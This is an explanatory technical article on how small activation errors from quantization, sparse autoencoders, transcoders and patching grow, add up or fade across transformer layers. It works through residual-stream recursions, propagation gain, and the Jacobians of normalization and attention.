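# How activation errors grow, add up or fade across the layers of a transformer

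## The residual stream and where its errors come from

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It represents each token (a piece of text, usually a word or part of a word) as a long vector of numbers, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and uses the final result to predict the next token. Engineers often round a model's weights to save memory, and researchers often replace a component with a simpler imitation whose parts they can interpret. Both changes introduce small errors into the vectors, and error propagation is the effect of the later layers on those errors.

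If an approximation at layer 3 of a 32-layer model is 2% off, the error in the model's output depends almost entirely on what the remaining 29 layers do to it. If every layer enlarged the error by 5% relative to the signal, 2% would become about 8%. At 10% a layer, it would become about 32%. If every layer instead reduced the error by 5%, it would shrink to less than 0.5%. All three rates look unremarkable for a single layer, and nobody can tell which is right from a diagram of the architecture.

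### The vector that every layer shares

The residual stream is the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer, or block, has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions, as a weighted average of vectors computed there. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, with a matrix multiplication, a simple nonlinear function and a second matrix multiplication. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the standard arrangement. With $h_{\ell-1}$ for the residual stream that enters block $\ell$, it is

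$$a_\ell = \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad m_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}+a_\ell)), \qquad h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}+a_\ell+m_\ell .$$

The sum $u_\ell = a_\ell + m_\ell$ is the block update. No block overwrites the stream, so an error in $h_3$ is still there in $h_{32}$ unless a later update cancels it. Every block in between also computes its update from a stream that contains the error.

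"Norm" in these equations rescales a vector to a standard size. The original transformer normalized after each part. Modern ones mostly normalize the input to each part and leave the stream itself alone, an arrangement known as pre-normalization. Two formulas are in common use. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2+\epsilon}},$$

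where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

After the last block, the output layer normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*). The results are scores called logits, $z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.

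### How errors get in

Here, an error, or perturbation, is the difference between the activations of an altered run and those of the original run on the same input. Its relative size is its norm (length) divided by the norm of the residual stream at the same layer.

Interpretability research is one major source of errors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognize. In the version that Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) describe in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, an encoder computes a value for each of many thousands of directions and keeps only the $k$ largest, typically 32. A decoder then sums those directions, weighted by their values, to give $\hat{x}$. Thirty-two directions cannot capture everything in $x$, so replacing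 $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the model introduces the error $\hat{x}-x$.

A transcoder is similar, but it learns to imitate a whole MLP, using sparse features to produce the MLP's output from its input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They used these to build a replacement model, a copy of the original in which the transcoder replaces every MLP. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, so the 2% in the opening example is optimistic.

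These percentages depend on how the error is measured and what it is compared with. Lawson and colleagues report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the *squared* norm of the error divided by the variance of the activations. An unexplained fraction of 2% therefore means the error is about 14% as long as the typical spread of the activations. A transcoder's error is usually reported as a share of the MLP's output. If that output is a tenth as long as the stream, an error 2% as long as the output is only 0.2% as long as the stream.

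Engineers introduce errors when they quantize a model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits by rounding each one to the nearest of a small set of permitted values. Four bits allow at most sixteen values, which the format rescales for each small group of weights. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, tested 76 quantized configurations from five model families. Four-bit weights usually preserved performance, two-bit weights often wrecked it, and three-bit results depended heavily on the task, the rounding method and the size of the model. Even four-bit rounding changes the weights considerably. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers, to a four-bit format. The cosine similarity between the original and rounded matrices was about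 0.9955, which corresponds to an error a little under a tenth of the size of the matrix.

Researchers introduce some errors deliberately. In activation patching, they overwrite an activation with one recorded on a different prompt, and in steering, they add a chosen vector to the stream to change the model's behaviour. Csordás and colleagues skipped whole layers, passing the stream on without those layers' updates, and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. The error in this case was the missing update, which is far larger than a rounding error.

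Ordinary floating-point arithmetic also introduces errors. The 16-bit format bfloat16, in which many models run, keeps eight significant binary digits, so storing a number in it can change that number by up to about 0.4%. Most work treats this rounding error as a minimum that is always present. For example, *DifFRACT* (2026) rebuilds parts of an image generator out of transcoders and adds corrections that should leave the outputs unchanged, but it describes them as matching the originals only "up to floating-point error".

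A patch at a single layer injects an error once, and the original weights in later layers determine how its size changes. With quantized weights or a full replacement model, every block adds error. At layer 20 of a quantized model, the measured difference combines inherited error, which was already in the stream when it reached the block, with source error, which the block would introduce even if its input were exact. (The next section gives the recursion that separates them.) *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three ways to test a set of imitation MLPs: replacing only one layer, replacing all of them but feeding each the clean stream from the original model, or replacing all of them and letting errors carry through to later layers. The three tests would give similar results for a perfect imitation, but an imperfect one can score well on the first or second and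 still do badly on the third.

### A stream that gets longer

Relative error is measured against the residual stream's norm, which usually grows with depth. The simplest explanation, given in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025), treats the layers' updates as independent random vectors of length 1. The expected squared norm after $L$ updates is then $L$, so the norm grows roughly as $\sqrt{L}$. Trained updates are not independent. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that updates pointing partly in the stream's direction lengthen it faster, and that only updates that systematically point against it would stop the growth.

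In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that the norm in GPT2-XL, an older 48-layer model from OpenAI, grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or nearly fivefold in total. The first token position follows a different curve, though, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI the norm fell. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that most of the change happens in the first and last layers, with little in the middle. The size of the norm also varies widely between models. In *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models*, Shin (2026) recorded the norm at the last token of short prompts in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one, the median rose from 40.8 at layer 7 to 547.3 at layer 28, while the other two had medians of 19.0 and 28.1 at layer 24. An absolute error of 10 would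 therefore matter far more in some models than in others, since it is over half the smallest of these medians but under 2% of the largest.

This growth helps slightly, because an error of fixed length becomes smaller relative to the stream. A 2% error at layer 5 of GPT2-XL would be about 0.4% of the stream by layer 41 if its length didn't change. But the same dilution applies to the updates. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the norm of the block updates, relative to the stream, dropped sharply around the middle of the network and recovered only in the last few layers. Blocks in the second half therefore change the stream less, which limits how much they can amplify or correct an error.

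### What counts as a difference in the output

The most direct output measure is the change in the logits. It can mislead, because softmax ignores any constant added to all of them: every logit could rise by 100 and no probability would move. Most work therefore compares the probabilities themselves, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat{p}) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{\hat{p}_k},$$

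where $p$ comes from the original model and $\hat{p}$ from the altered one. It is zero when the two agree, and it weights each token by the probability the original model gave it, so changes among very unlikely tokens usually count for little.

Loss increase depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next in the text, because the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. An error can lower the loss by luck, as happened with one of Lawson and colleagues' autoencoders, which lowered it by 0.08. The last measure, the top-token flip rate, is the share of positions at which the most likely token changes. It does not distinguish a large change in the predicted probabilities from a small one that reverses a near-tie.

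These measures can disagree with each other and with the error in the residual stream. In Chen and colleagues' quantized Qwen3-32B, the stream after the last block had an average relative error of about 0.245 over three datasets, or about a quarter of the signal's length. But the KL divergence was only between 0.045 and 0.090, the loss rose by 0.019 to 0.040, and average accuracy over six benchmarks fell by 0.43 percentage points. The top token flipped at 8.3% to 12.7% of positions, which is rather more than the other figures would suggest. The measures also ranked the datasets differently. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the loss rose most but the top token flipped least.

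The final normalization is part of the reason so much internal error disappears. If an altered run ended with a stream pointing the same way as the original but twice as long, the relative error would be 100%, yet the output would be essentially unchanged. The effect on the output at this point therefore depends mainly on the angle between the two streams. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the error was mostly in the angle, with an average rotation of about 12.5° after normalization.

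A token's logit depends on the angle between the normalized stream and that token's row of $W_U$. In a space of thousands of dimensions, rotating the stream in a random direction barely changes its angle to any one row. Averaged over the vocabulary, those angles changed by only 0.16°, roughly 79 times less than the stream's own rotation. A calculation that assumes a uniformly random direction of rotation predicts a factor of about 90. The tokens with the highest logits, which dominate the KL divergence, also tend to lie at smaller angles to the stream, which makes their logits proportionally steadier. This explanation depends on the assumption of randomness. Chen and colleagues grant that actual rotations need not be random, and the effect of an error that pointed straight at one token's row would not be reduced in this way.

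A larger reconstruction error can also do less damage to the output. When Lawson and colleagues replaced activations with SAE reconstructions, loss rose by 0.759 in GPT-2 small with 9.3% of the variance unexplained, but by only 0.347 in Llama 3.2 3B with 29.9% unexplained. This comparison is loose because the models differ. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, make a tighter one within a single model, Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and passed the result through a learned linear map. This reconstructed the MLP outputs much worse than transcoders did, but gave a lower KL divergence. The map had an advantage because it was trained partly on KL divergence, but the result still shows that a smaller internal error does not guarantee a more faithful output.

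### Why it matters for tracing a computation

An engineer who quantizes a model can test its output directly, but someone who wants to explain the model can't check the explanation that way. In a typical explanation, a feature at layer 3 activates another at layer 12, which raises the probability of a certain word. Every step comes from a replacement model whose activations are slightly wrong. If later blocks reduce these errors, the explanation may well apply to the original model, but if they amplify them, a long chain of steps may describe only the replacement. Ameisen and colleagues warn that reconstruction errors "can compound across layers", and their best replacement model for a small 18-layer network chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

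Their remedy is to study one prompt at a time. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how they freeze the attention patterns and normalization statistics recorded from the original model on that prompt, then add a correction to each layer so that the activations match exactly. This removes the errors from the output, but each one still appears in the explanation as a separate node. Error nodes have no inputs, so a path traced back from the output to one of them stops there. The corrections are also fixed for the prompt, so they stay the same when a researcher alters an early feature to test the explanation, even where the original model's activations would have changed.

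## Writing down how errors combine from layer to layer

Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream after block $\ell$ in the original run and $\hat h_\ell$ the same vector in the altered run, so the error is $e_\ell = \hat h_\ell - h_\ell$. Write $F_\ell$ for the function that computes the original block's update from the stream, and $\hat F_\ell$ for the altered version, which may have rounded weights or a transcoder inside. Each run adds its own update to its own stream, and subtracting one run from the other gives

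$$e_\ell = e_{\ell-1} + \hat F_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1}) - F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The two updates differ because the functions differ and also because their inputs differ. Adding and subtracting $\hat F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$, the altered block's update on the clean input, separates these causes:

$$e_\ell = \underbrace{e_{\ell-1}}_{\text{inherited}} + \underbrace{\hat F_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1}) - \hat F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})}_{\text{response } r_\ell} + \underbrace{\hat F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) - F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})}_{\text{source error } s_\ell}.$$

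This recursion is exact for errors of any size. After a patch at a single layer, the source errors of the later blocks are zero, so only the response can change the error.

The split is not unique. Chen and colleagues note that one can equally well add and subtract $F_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1})$, which gives the original block's response and a source error measured on the altered input. Xu (2026), in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization*, shows where the two versions differ by taking a block whose update is a single matrix product $Wh$. If rounding changes $W$ by $\Delta W$, the error after the block is

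$$e_\ell = e_{\ell-1} + W e_{\ell-1} + \Delta W\, h_{\ell-1} + \Delta W\, e_{\ell-1}.$$

The last term is the weight error acting on the inherited error. One version counts it as response and the other as source error, while Zhou and colleagues treat it as a separate interaction term. With weights that are off by a tenth, it is usually about a tenth as large as $We_{\ell-1}$, so how it is classified seldom matters much. Source errors are easier to measure on clean inputs, because a researcher can work one block at a time using activations saved from the original model.

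### Following each error to the last layer

A block responds almost linearly to a small enough error. If $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of the block's update, meaning the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the incoming stream, then $r_\ell \approx J_\ell e_{\ell-1}$ and

$$e_\ell \approx (I+J_\ell)\,e_{\ell-1} + s_\ell .$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the skip path, which carries the old error forward unchanged. Both runs normally start from the same token embeddings, so $e_0 = 0$. The error after one block is then $s_1$, after two it is $(I+J_2)s_1 + s_2$, and after three it is $(I+J_3)(I+J_2)s_1 + (I+J_3)s_2 + s_3$. Continuing to the last block gives

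$$e_L \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (I+J_L)(I+J_{L-1})\cdots(I+J_{\ell+1})\, s_\ell .$$

The final error is therefore a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the error introduced at that layer, as transformed by every later block.

The approximation becomes inaccurate when an error is large enough that the derivatives at $\hat h$ differ noticeably from those at $h$, as could easily happen with a transcoder that is 20% off. Replacing each $J_\ell$ with the average of $\hat F_\ell$'s Jacobian along the straight line from $h_{\ell-1}$ to $\hat h_{\ell-1}$ makes the sum exact. But those averages depend on the error, so doubling a source error no longer doubles its effect.

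The propagation gain of a block is the factor by which it changes the length of the inherited error, $g_\ell = \|(I+J_\ell)e_{\ell-1}\| / \|e_{\ell-1}\|$. *Chaos in reason*, a 2026 paper on chain-of-thought models, expands the square of the numerator into three terms. If $\rho$ is the length of the response divided by the length of the inherited error, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, the expansion becomes

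$$g_\ell^2 = 1 + \rho^2 + 2c\rho .$$

A gain below 1 requires $c < -\rho/2$, so a block shrinks an error only if its response points against that error. Suppose the response is 0.3 times as long as the error. At a cosine of $-0.5$ the error shrinks by 11%, and at $-0.15$ its length stays the same. If the response is perpendicular to the error, the error grows by 4.4%. That looks harmless, but 31 such blocks in a row would make the error 3.8 times as long. The size of $J_\ell$ alone therefore can't show whether a block amplifies or absorbs. (Worst-case inequalities, such as those of Xu and *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025), assume the least favourable direction at every block.)

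### Adding, multiplying and absorbing

In the simplest case, every block has the same gain $g$ in every direction. An error from layer $\ell$ reaches the end multiplied by $g^{L-\ell}$, and the sum of these errors falls into one of three regimes.

With a gain near 1, each source error keeps about its original size, and the errors *add*. With a gain above 1, they *multiply*. The earliest errors grow the most, and the total rises exponentially with depth. With a gain below 1, later blocks *absorb* earlier errors, and the total levels off as depth increases. Whether a gain counts as near 1 depends on the depth. A gain of 1.01 makes an error 1.36 times as long over 31 blocks, but 2.7 times as long over 100.

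Adding has two very different cases. If $L$ errors of length $s$ all arrive pointing the same way, their sum has length $Ls$. If they arrive in unrelated directions, which are nearly perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions, the squared lengths add instead and the total is only $\sqrt{L}\,s$. For a general gain the two totals are

$$\text{aligned: } s\sum_{k=0}^{L-1} g^k, \qquad \text{unrelated: } s\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{L-1} g^{2k}} .$$

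Suppose that a model has 32 layers, that each layer introduces a source error 0.02 times as long as the stream, and that the stream's length stays fixed.

| Gain per block | First layer's error at the end | Total, unrelated directions | Total, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 1.05 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1.5 |

A total of 1.5 would mean that the error vector is longer than the stream vector itself, which is far outside the range where the linear approximation holds. The total therefore indicates only that the error does not stay small.

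In this example, the directions of the errors matter more than the gain. Unrelated errors at a gain of 1.05 end up slightly smaller than aligned errors at 0.95, so a final error of about 0.3 isn't enough to tell which case produced it. The two cases differ in which layers contribute most of the error. With aligned errors, the first 16 layers supply 69% of the total at a gain of 1.05 but only 31% at 0.95. An engineer with a few extra bits would therefore want to use them in the early layers at a gain of 1.05 and in the late layers at 0.95.

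Even slight alignment between errors can make their total much larger. At a gain of 1, an average cosine of 0.1 between pairs of errors would give a total of 0.23, about double the figure for unrelated directions. The cosine is measured at the last layer, after the intervening blocks have changed the errors' directions, so two errors that started out perpendicular can arrive aligned.

The square-root rule also assumes contributions of equal size. Chen and colleagues quantized untrained, randomly initialized copies of Qwen3-32B. Each block's change to the error was almost exactly perpendicular to the error already present, and the squared lengths added up to within about 0.1%. But the error grew roughly as $\ell^{0.80}$, faster than a square root, because later blocks made larger changes than earlier ones.

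### What the gain measures

The same run can fall into different regimes depending on how a researcher measures the error, and the choice between absolute and relative error matters most. A block's relative gain is its absolute gain times $\|h_{\ell-1}\|/\|h_\ell\|$, so it is lower than the absolute gain when the stream gets longer. In GPT2-XL, the stream grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41. Over those layers, an error that grew by 2% per layer would double in length, and so count as multiplying, but it would fall to 42% of its original size relative to the stream, and so count as absorbed.

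In *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) conclude from their worst-case bound that numerical stability depends on how the residual stream grows as well as on the size of the weights. In the randomly initialized Qwen3-32B, absolute error grew as $\ell^{0.80}$, but relative error grew only as $\ell^{0.30}$. One would expect this difference if the stream's length grew as $\sqrt{\ell}$.

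Chen and colleagues derive an exact recursion for the relative error $R_\ell = \|e_\ell\|/\|h_\ell\|$. With $\Delta u_\ell = r_\ell + s_\ell$ for the total error in the block's update $u_\ell$, it is

$$R_\ell^2 - R_{\ell-1}^2 = \frac{\|u_\ell\|^2}{\|h_\ell\|^2}\left(\frac{\|\Delta u_\ell\|^2}{\|u_\ell\|^2} - R_{\ell-1}^2\right) + \frac{2\langle e_{\ell-1}, \Delta u_\ell\rangle}{\|h_\ell\|^2} - \frac{2\langle h_{\ell-1}, u_\ell\rangle}{\|h_\ell\|^2}\,R_{\ell-1}^2 ,$$

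where the angle brackets are dot products. Other things being equal, a block raises the relative error if its update is less accurate, in relative terms, than the stream it joins. It lowers the relative error if $\Delta u_\ell$ points against the inherited error, or if its ordinary update points along the stream and so lengthens it.

Some work reports gains on the norm and some on the squared norm. A gain of 1.05 on the squared norm is only about 1.025 on the norm, so over 31 blocks it makes an error 2.1 times as long rather than 4.5 times. Zhou and colleagues use squared relative errors. Their recurrence is

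$$R_\ell^2 \approx G_\ell R_{\ell-1}^2 + Q_\ell ,$$

where $Q_\ell$ is the squared relative source error and $G_\ell$ is the gain on the squared relative norm. It leaves out any overlap between old and new errors, so it can describe only unrelated directions. For the 32-layer example with a gain of 1 it gives a total of 0.11, even if the errors are in fact aligned and have reached 0.64. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to Qwen3 models with three-bit weights, it closely reproduced the measured error, which suggests that the overlaps there were small.

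Token positions complicate the calculation because attention moves information between them. The response at one position includes the effects of errors at earlier positions:

$$r_{\ell,i} \approx \sum_{j\le i} J_{\ell,ij}\, e_{\ell-1,j} .$$

Budzinskiy and colleagues write the Jacobian of attention as one large matrix covering every position, with zeros for the effect of later tokens on earlier ones. A position that had no error can therefore acquire one from earlier positions, and a gain calculated at that position alone will not account for it. The recursion still holds if $e_\ell$ is the vector of errors at all positions stacked together.

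The way errors are averaged over positions can also change the result. Suppose 99 positions have streams of length 1 with errors of length 0.2, and one position has a stream of length 100 with an error of length 1. The average relative error is about 20%. But if a researcher sums the squared lengths of the errors and of the streams over all positions, divides the first sum by the second and takes the square root, the relative error is about 2%, because the one long stream dominates the denominator.

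Similar imbalances affect real measurements. Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of quantized models of different sizes and tested whether the one with less internal error also kept more of its performance. An error ratio pooled over all layers and channels (the individual entries of the stream vector) ranked 47.7% of pairs correctly, no better than chance, while summaries based on typical channels ranked 88% to 89% correctly. Chen and colleagues set aside the 0.28% of positions where quantization had changed the stream vector's length by more than half at some layer. Including those positions raised the average final error only from 0.147 to 0.148, but their estimate of the share of added error cancelled by the blocks fell from 50% to 30%.

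Measuring at the output changes the scale once more. If $\Delta z$ is the change in the logits that $e_L$ causes, the KL divergence depends on its square. For small changes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p) \approx \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_{k\sim p}(\Delta z_k),$$

as follows from Chen and colleagues' expansion of the log-probabilities. Doubling a small hidden error therefore roughly quadruples the KL divergence. A plot of KL divergence against depth can look like multiplication when aligned errors are merely adding.

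### Different regimes in the same model

The gain can vary with depth. If an error from the first layer passes through ten blocks with a gain of 1.1 and then 21 with a gain of 0.95, it grows to 2.6 times its original length before shrinking to 0.88 times. Someone who measured the error only at the start and end would miss the growth in between. Trained models also vary with depth. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that the largest stretching factor of the residual Jacobians in GPT-2 Medium fell from about 18 at layer 0 to 0.75 at layer 20, though in Pythia-410M it was still about 4.5 at layer 20.

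The gain also depends on direction. Suppose the stream has 4,096 dimensions, and every block multiplies errors by 1.1 along one fixed direction and by 0.9 along all the others. After 31 blocks, an error along the growing direction is 19 times its original length. A random error typically has only about 1/64 of its length in that direction, so it ends at 0.30 times its original length and appears to have been absorbed. Almost all of what remains points along the growing direction. A test with random errors would therefore not reveal how much a source error pointing that way would grow.

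Measuring the error along a single direction can also mislead. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after a vector was added to the residual stream, the part of the error along that vector decayed exponentially over later layers. This is absorption along one direction, but the blocks may also have turned some of the error into other directions, which the projection does not measure.

Unlike the blocks in the example, real blocks do not share one fixed direction in which errors grow. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) found that the most stretched directions in one layer's output align hardly better than chance with the directions the next layer stretches most. An error that grows quickly in one block may therefore grow much less in the next.

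## How attention, MLPs, normalization and the skip path each change a perturbation

A block's response to an error depends on its normalization, attention and MLP, and the skip path adds that response to the error already in the stream. Each component's Jacobian gives its response to a very small error at a particular input. The component's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between any two inputs in a given set. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. For a smooth function on a convex set, such as a ball, the Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian on that set.

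### Normalization

Leaving aside the learned scales and the tiny constant $\epsilon$, RMSNorm divides a vector $x$ by its root-mean-square size $S = \|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. The product rule gives two terms, one for the change in $x$ and one for the change in $S$. The gradient of $S$ is $x/(dS)$, and $dS^2 = \|x\|^2$, so

$$J_{\mathrm{RMS}} = \frac{I}{S} - \frac{x x^\top}{d S^3} = \frac{1}{S}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right).$$

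The matrix in brackets is a projection that removes the part of an error along $x$. That part only changes the length of $x$, which normalization undoes. The factor $1/S$ rescales the rest of the error.

The vector $x = (3, 4)$ has length 5 and $S \approx 3.54$, so RMSNorm turns it into $(0.85, 1.13)$. An error of $(0.3, 0.4)$ points along $x$ and leaves the output unchanged. An error of $(-0.4, 0.3)$ has the same length, 0.5, but is perpendicular to $x$, and it changes the output by $0.5/3.54 \approx 0.14$. The error is 10% of the vector's length both before and after RMSNorm. An error of $(0, 0.5)$ has a component of length 0.4 along $x$ and one of length 0.3 perpendicular to it. The Jacobian predicts a change of 0.085, and the exact change is 0.078.

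*Chaos in reason* describes normalization as counteracting the expansion that attention and MLPs cause, both through the projection and through the division by $S$. For a random error, almost all of this effect comes from the division. In a real stream with 4,096 dimensions, the projection removes the part of the error along $x$, which shortens it by only about 0.01%.

The division can also enlarge an error. Shin measured median stream lengths from 19 to 547. In a stream with 4,096 entries, those two lengths would make $S$ about 0.30 and 8.6. Normalization would then make the same absolute error 3.4 times longer in the short stream and 8.6 times shorter in the long one.

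The same error therefore does more damage when the activation is short. If $x$ is $(0.3, 0.4)$ instead of $(3, 4)$, the error $(-0.4, 0.3)$ is as long as $x$ itself and rotates the output by 45°. The constant $\epsilon$ keeps $S$ from falling below $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so the factor stays finite, but with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ it can still reach 1,000. *ROAD* (2026) points out that the RMSNorm Jacobian reaches its worst case only near the zero vector. The Lipschitz constant of normalization therefore describes inputs far shorter than the streams in Shin's measurements.

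LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, so it removes a second direction, the one in which every entry changes by the same amount. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, gives the Jacobian with learned scales included:

$$J_{\mathrm{LN}} = \frac{\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{\mathbf 1 \mathbf 1^\top}{d} - \frac{\hat x \hat x^\top}{d}\right),$$

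where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones, $\hat x$ is the normalized vector before scaling, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the entries, with $\epsilon$ included. *KiteNorm* (2026) proves that the matrix in brackets is a projection as well, so it never stretches an error. In two dimensions it would remove everything. The vectors $(3, 4)$ and $(2.6, 4.3)$ both become $(-1, 1)$ if $\epsilon$ is zero. With thousands of dimensions, losing one more direction makes little difference.

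The learned scales $\gamma$ multiply the entries after the projection, so a scale of 3 triples the error in its entry and a scale near 0 nearly removes it. Two errors of equal length can therefore have very different sizes after the same normalization, depending on which entries they occupy. At a given input, the spectral norm of the normalization's Jacobian is at most the largest $|\gamma_i|$ divided by $\sigma$.

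### Attention

An attention head computes a query $q_i$ at each position $i$, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ at each position $j$ up to $i$. All three are linear functions of the normalized stream. The head scores each pair with $z_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, applies softmax to get weights $a_{ij}$, and outputs the average $y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. A further matrix then maps the output back to the stream. For a small error,

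$$\delta y_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, \delta v_j + \sum_{j\le i} \delta a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

In the first term the values change and the weights stay fixed. In the second, the weights change and the values stay fixed.

The first term is a weighted average of the errors in the values. Since the weights are never negative and add up to 1, it cannot be longer than the longest of those errors. If 100 positions with equally long errors in unrelated directions receive equal weight, the average error is a tenth as long as each. But the values may also partly cancel when averaged, so the error may not shrink relative to the averaged value.

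Through this term, the attention matrix can't increase the largest error at any single position, but it can increase the total error across positions, as Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) make clear in *How Smooth Is Attention?* *Chaos in reason* concludes that the matrix can mix errors but not stretch them, which is true only of the largest error. Suppose 100 positions give all their weight to one earlier token, whose value has an error of length 1. Each position then has an error of length 1, and the errors stacked into one vector have length $\sqrt{100} = 10$.

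The second term depends on how softmax turns changed scores into changed weights. For one position, with $a$ for its weights,

$$\delta a = \left(\mathrm{diag}(a) - a a^\top\right)\delta z, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta a_j = a_j\Big(\delta z_j - \sum_k a_k\, \delta z_k\Big).$$

Each weight changes in proportion to its own size and to how much its score moved relative to the average. Substituting this into the second term gives $\sum_j a_j\,\delta z_j\,(v_j - y)$. A shift in attention therefore has no effect if the values involved are the same, and a large effect if they are far apart.

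*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that softmax changes the attention weights by at most half as much as the scores change, measured in any standard p-norm. Earlier work had mostly assumed a constant of 1. The ratio is largest when a position splits its weight evenly between two tokens. If one score then rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, the weights change from 0.5 each to about 0.55 and 0.45, almost exactly half the change in the scores. If one token already had 99% of the weight, the ratio would be about 0.02.

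The concentration of attention is a poor guide to how sensitive it is to small changes in its scores. Emadi computes the most weight that can move if each score may change by a fixed small amount, and finds that this depends on whether some group of tokens holds close to half the weight. Five tokens with a fifth each give 96% of the maximum, whereas one token with 90% reduces it to 36%. In three training runs of a 774-million-parameter model, the average largest weight rose from 0.01 to 0.17, yet the median sensitivity never fell below 99.5% of the maximum at any layer sampled. A minority of positions had already become much less sensitive, and the runs covered only 131 million tokens, so later training may differ.

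### Why attention has no fixed Lipschitz constant

The bound of 1/2 applies to softmax alone. An error in a query changes each score in proportion to the length of the corresponding key, and the changed weights multiply the values. The response to a fixed error can therefore grow with the square of the size of the inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) uses this to prove that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded.

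A small example illustrates the one-dimensional version of their proof. Let three positions hold the numbers 10, $-10$ and 0, and let each number be its own query, key and value. At the last position every score is 0, so the output is the plain average, which is also 0. Changing the last number to 0.01 changes the first two scores to 0.1 and $-0.1$, and the output becomes 0.67, so the error has grown 67-fold. For very small errors, the growth factor is the variance of the three numbers plus 1/3. With 100 and $-100$ in place of 10 and $-10$, it would be about 6,667, and it increases without limit as the numbers move further apart.

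Normalization rules out such inputs. It keeps every vector that enters attention within some radius $R$, which depends only on the learned scales and shifts. Castin and colleagues derive a bound for a single head with inputs of this kind. For the masked attention of language models, in which no position receives information from later ones, it is

$$\mathrm{Lip} \le \sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (n+1) + n},$$

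where $n$ is the number of positions, $V$ is the value matrix, $A$ combines the query and key matrices, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the spectral norm. If everything else is fixed, the bound grows like $\sqrt{n}$. The example of 100 positions sharing one faulty token shows how an actual error can grow at that rate.

A second bound, $\|V\|(1 + 3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}$, does not depend on $n$. It is the smaller of the two once the sequence is long enough, but the exponential makes it enormous. Castin and colleagues show that for unmasked attention the constant can keep growing like $\sqrt{n}$ until $n$ is about $e^{2\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ depends on $R$ and $A$. They estimate $\kappa$ at roughly 100 to 1,000 in GPT-2 and BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Even when $\kappa$ is 100, $e^{2\kappa}$ is above $10^{86}$ tokens, so the length-independent regime has no practical importance.

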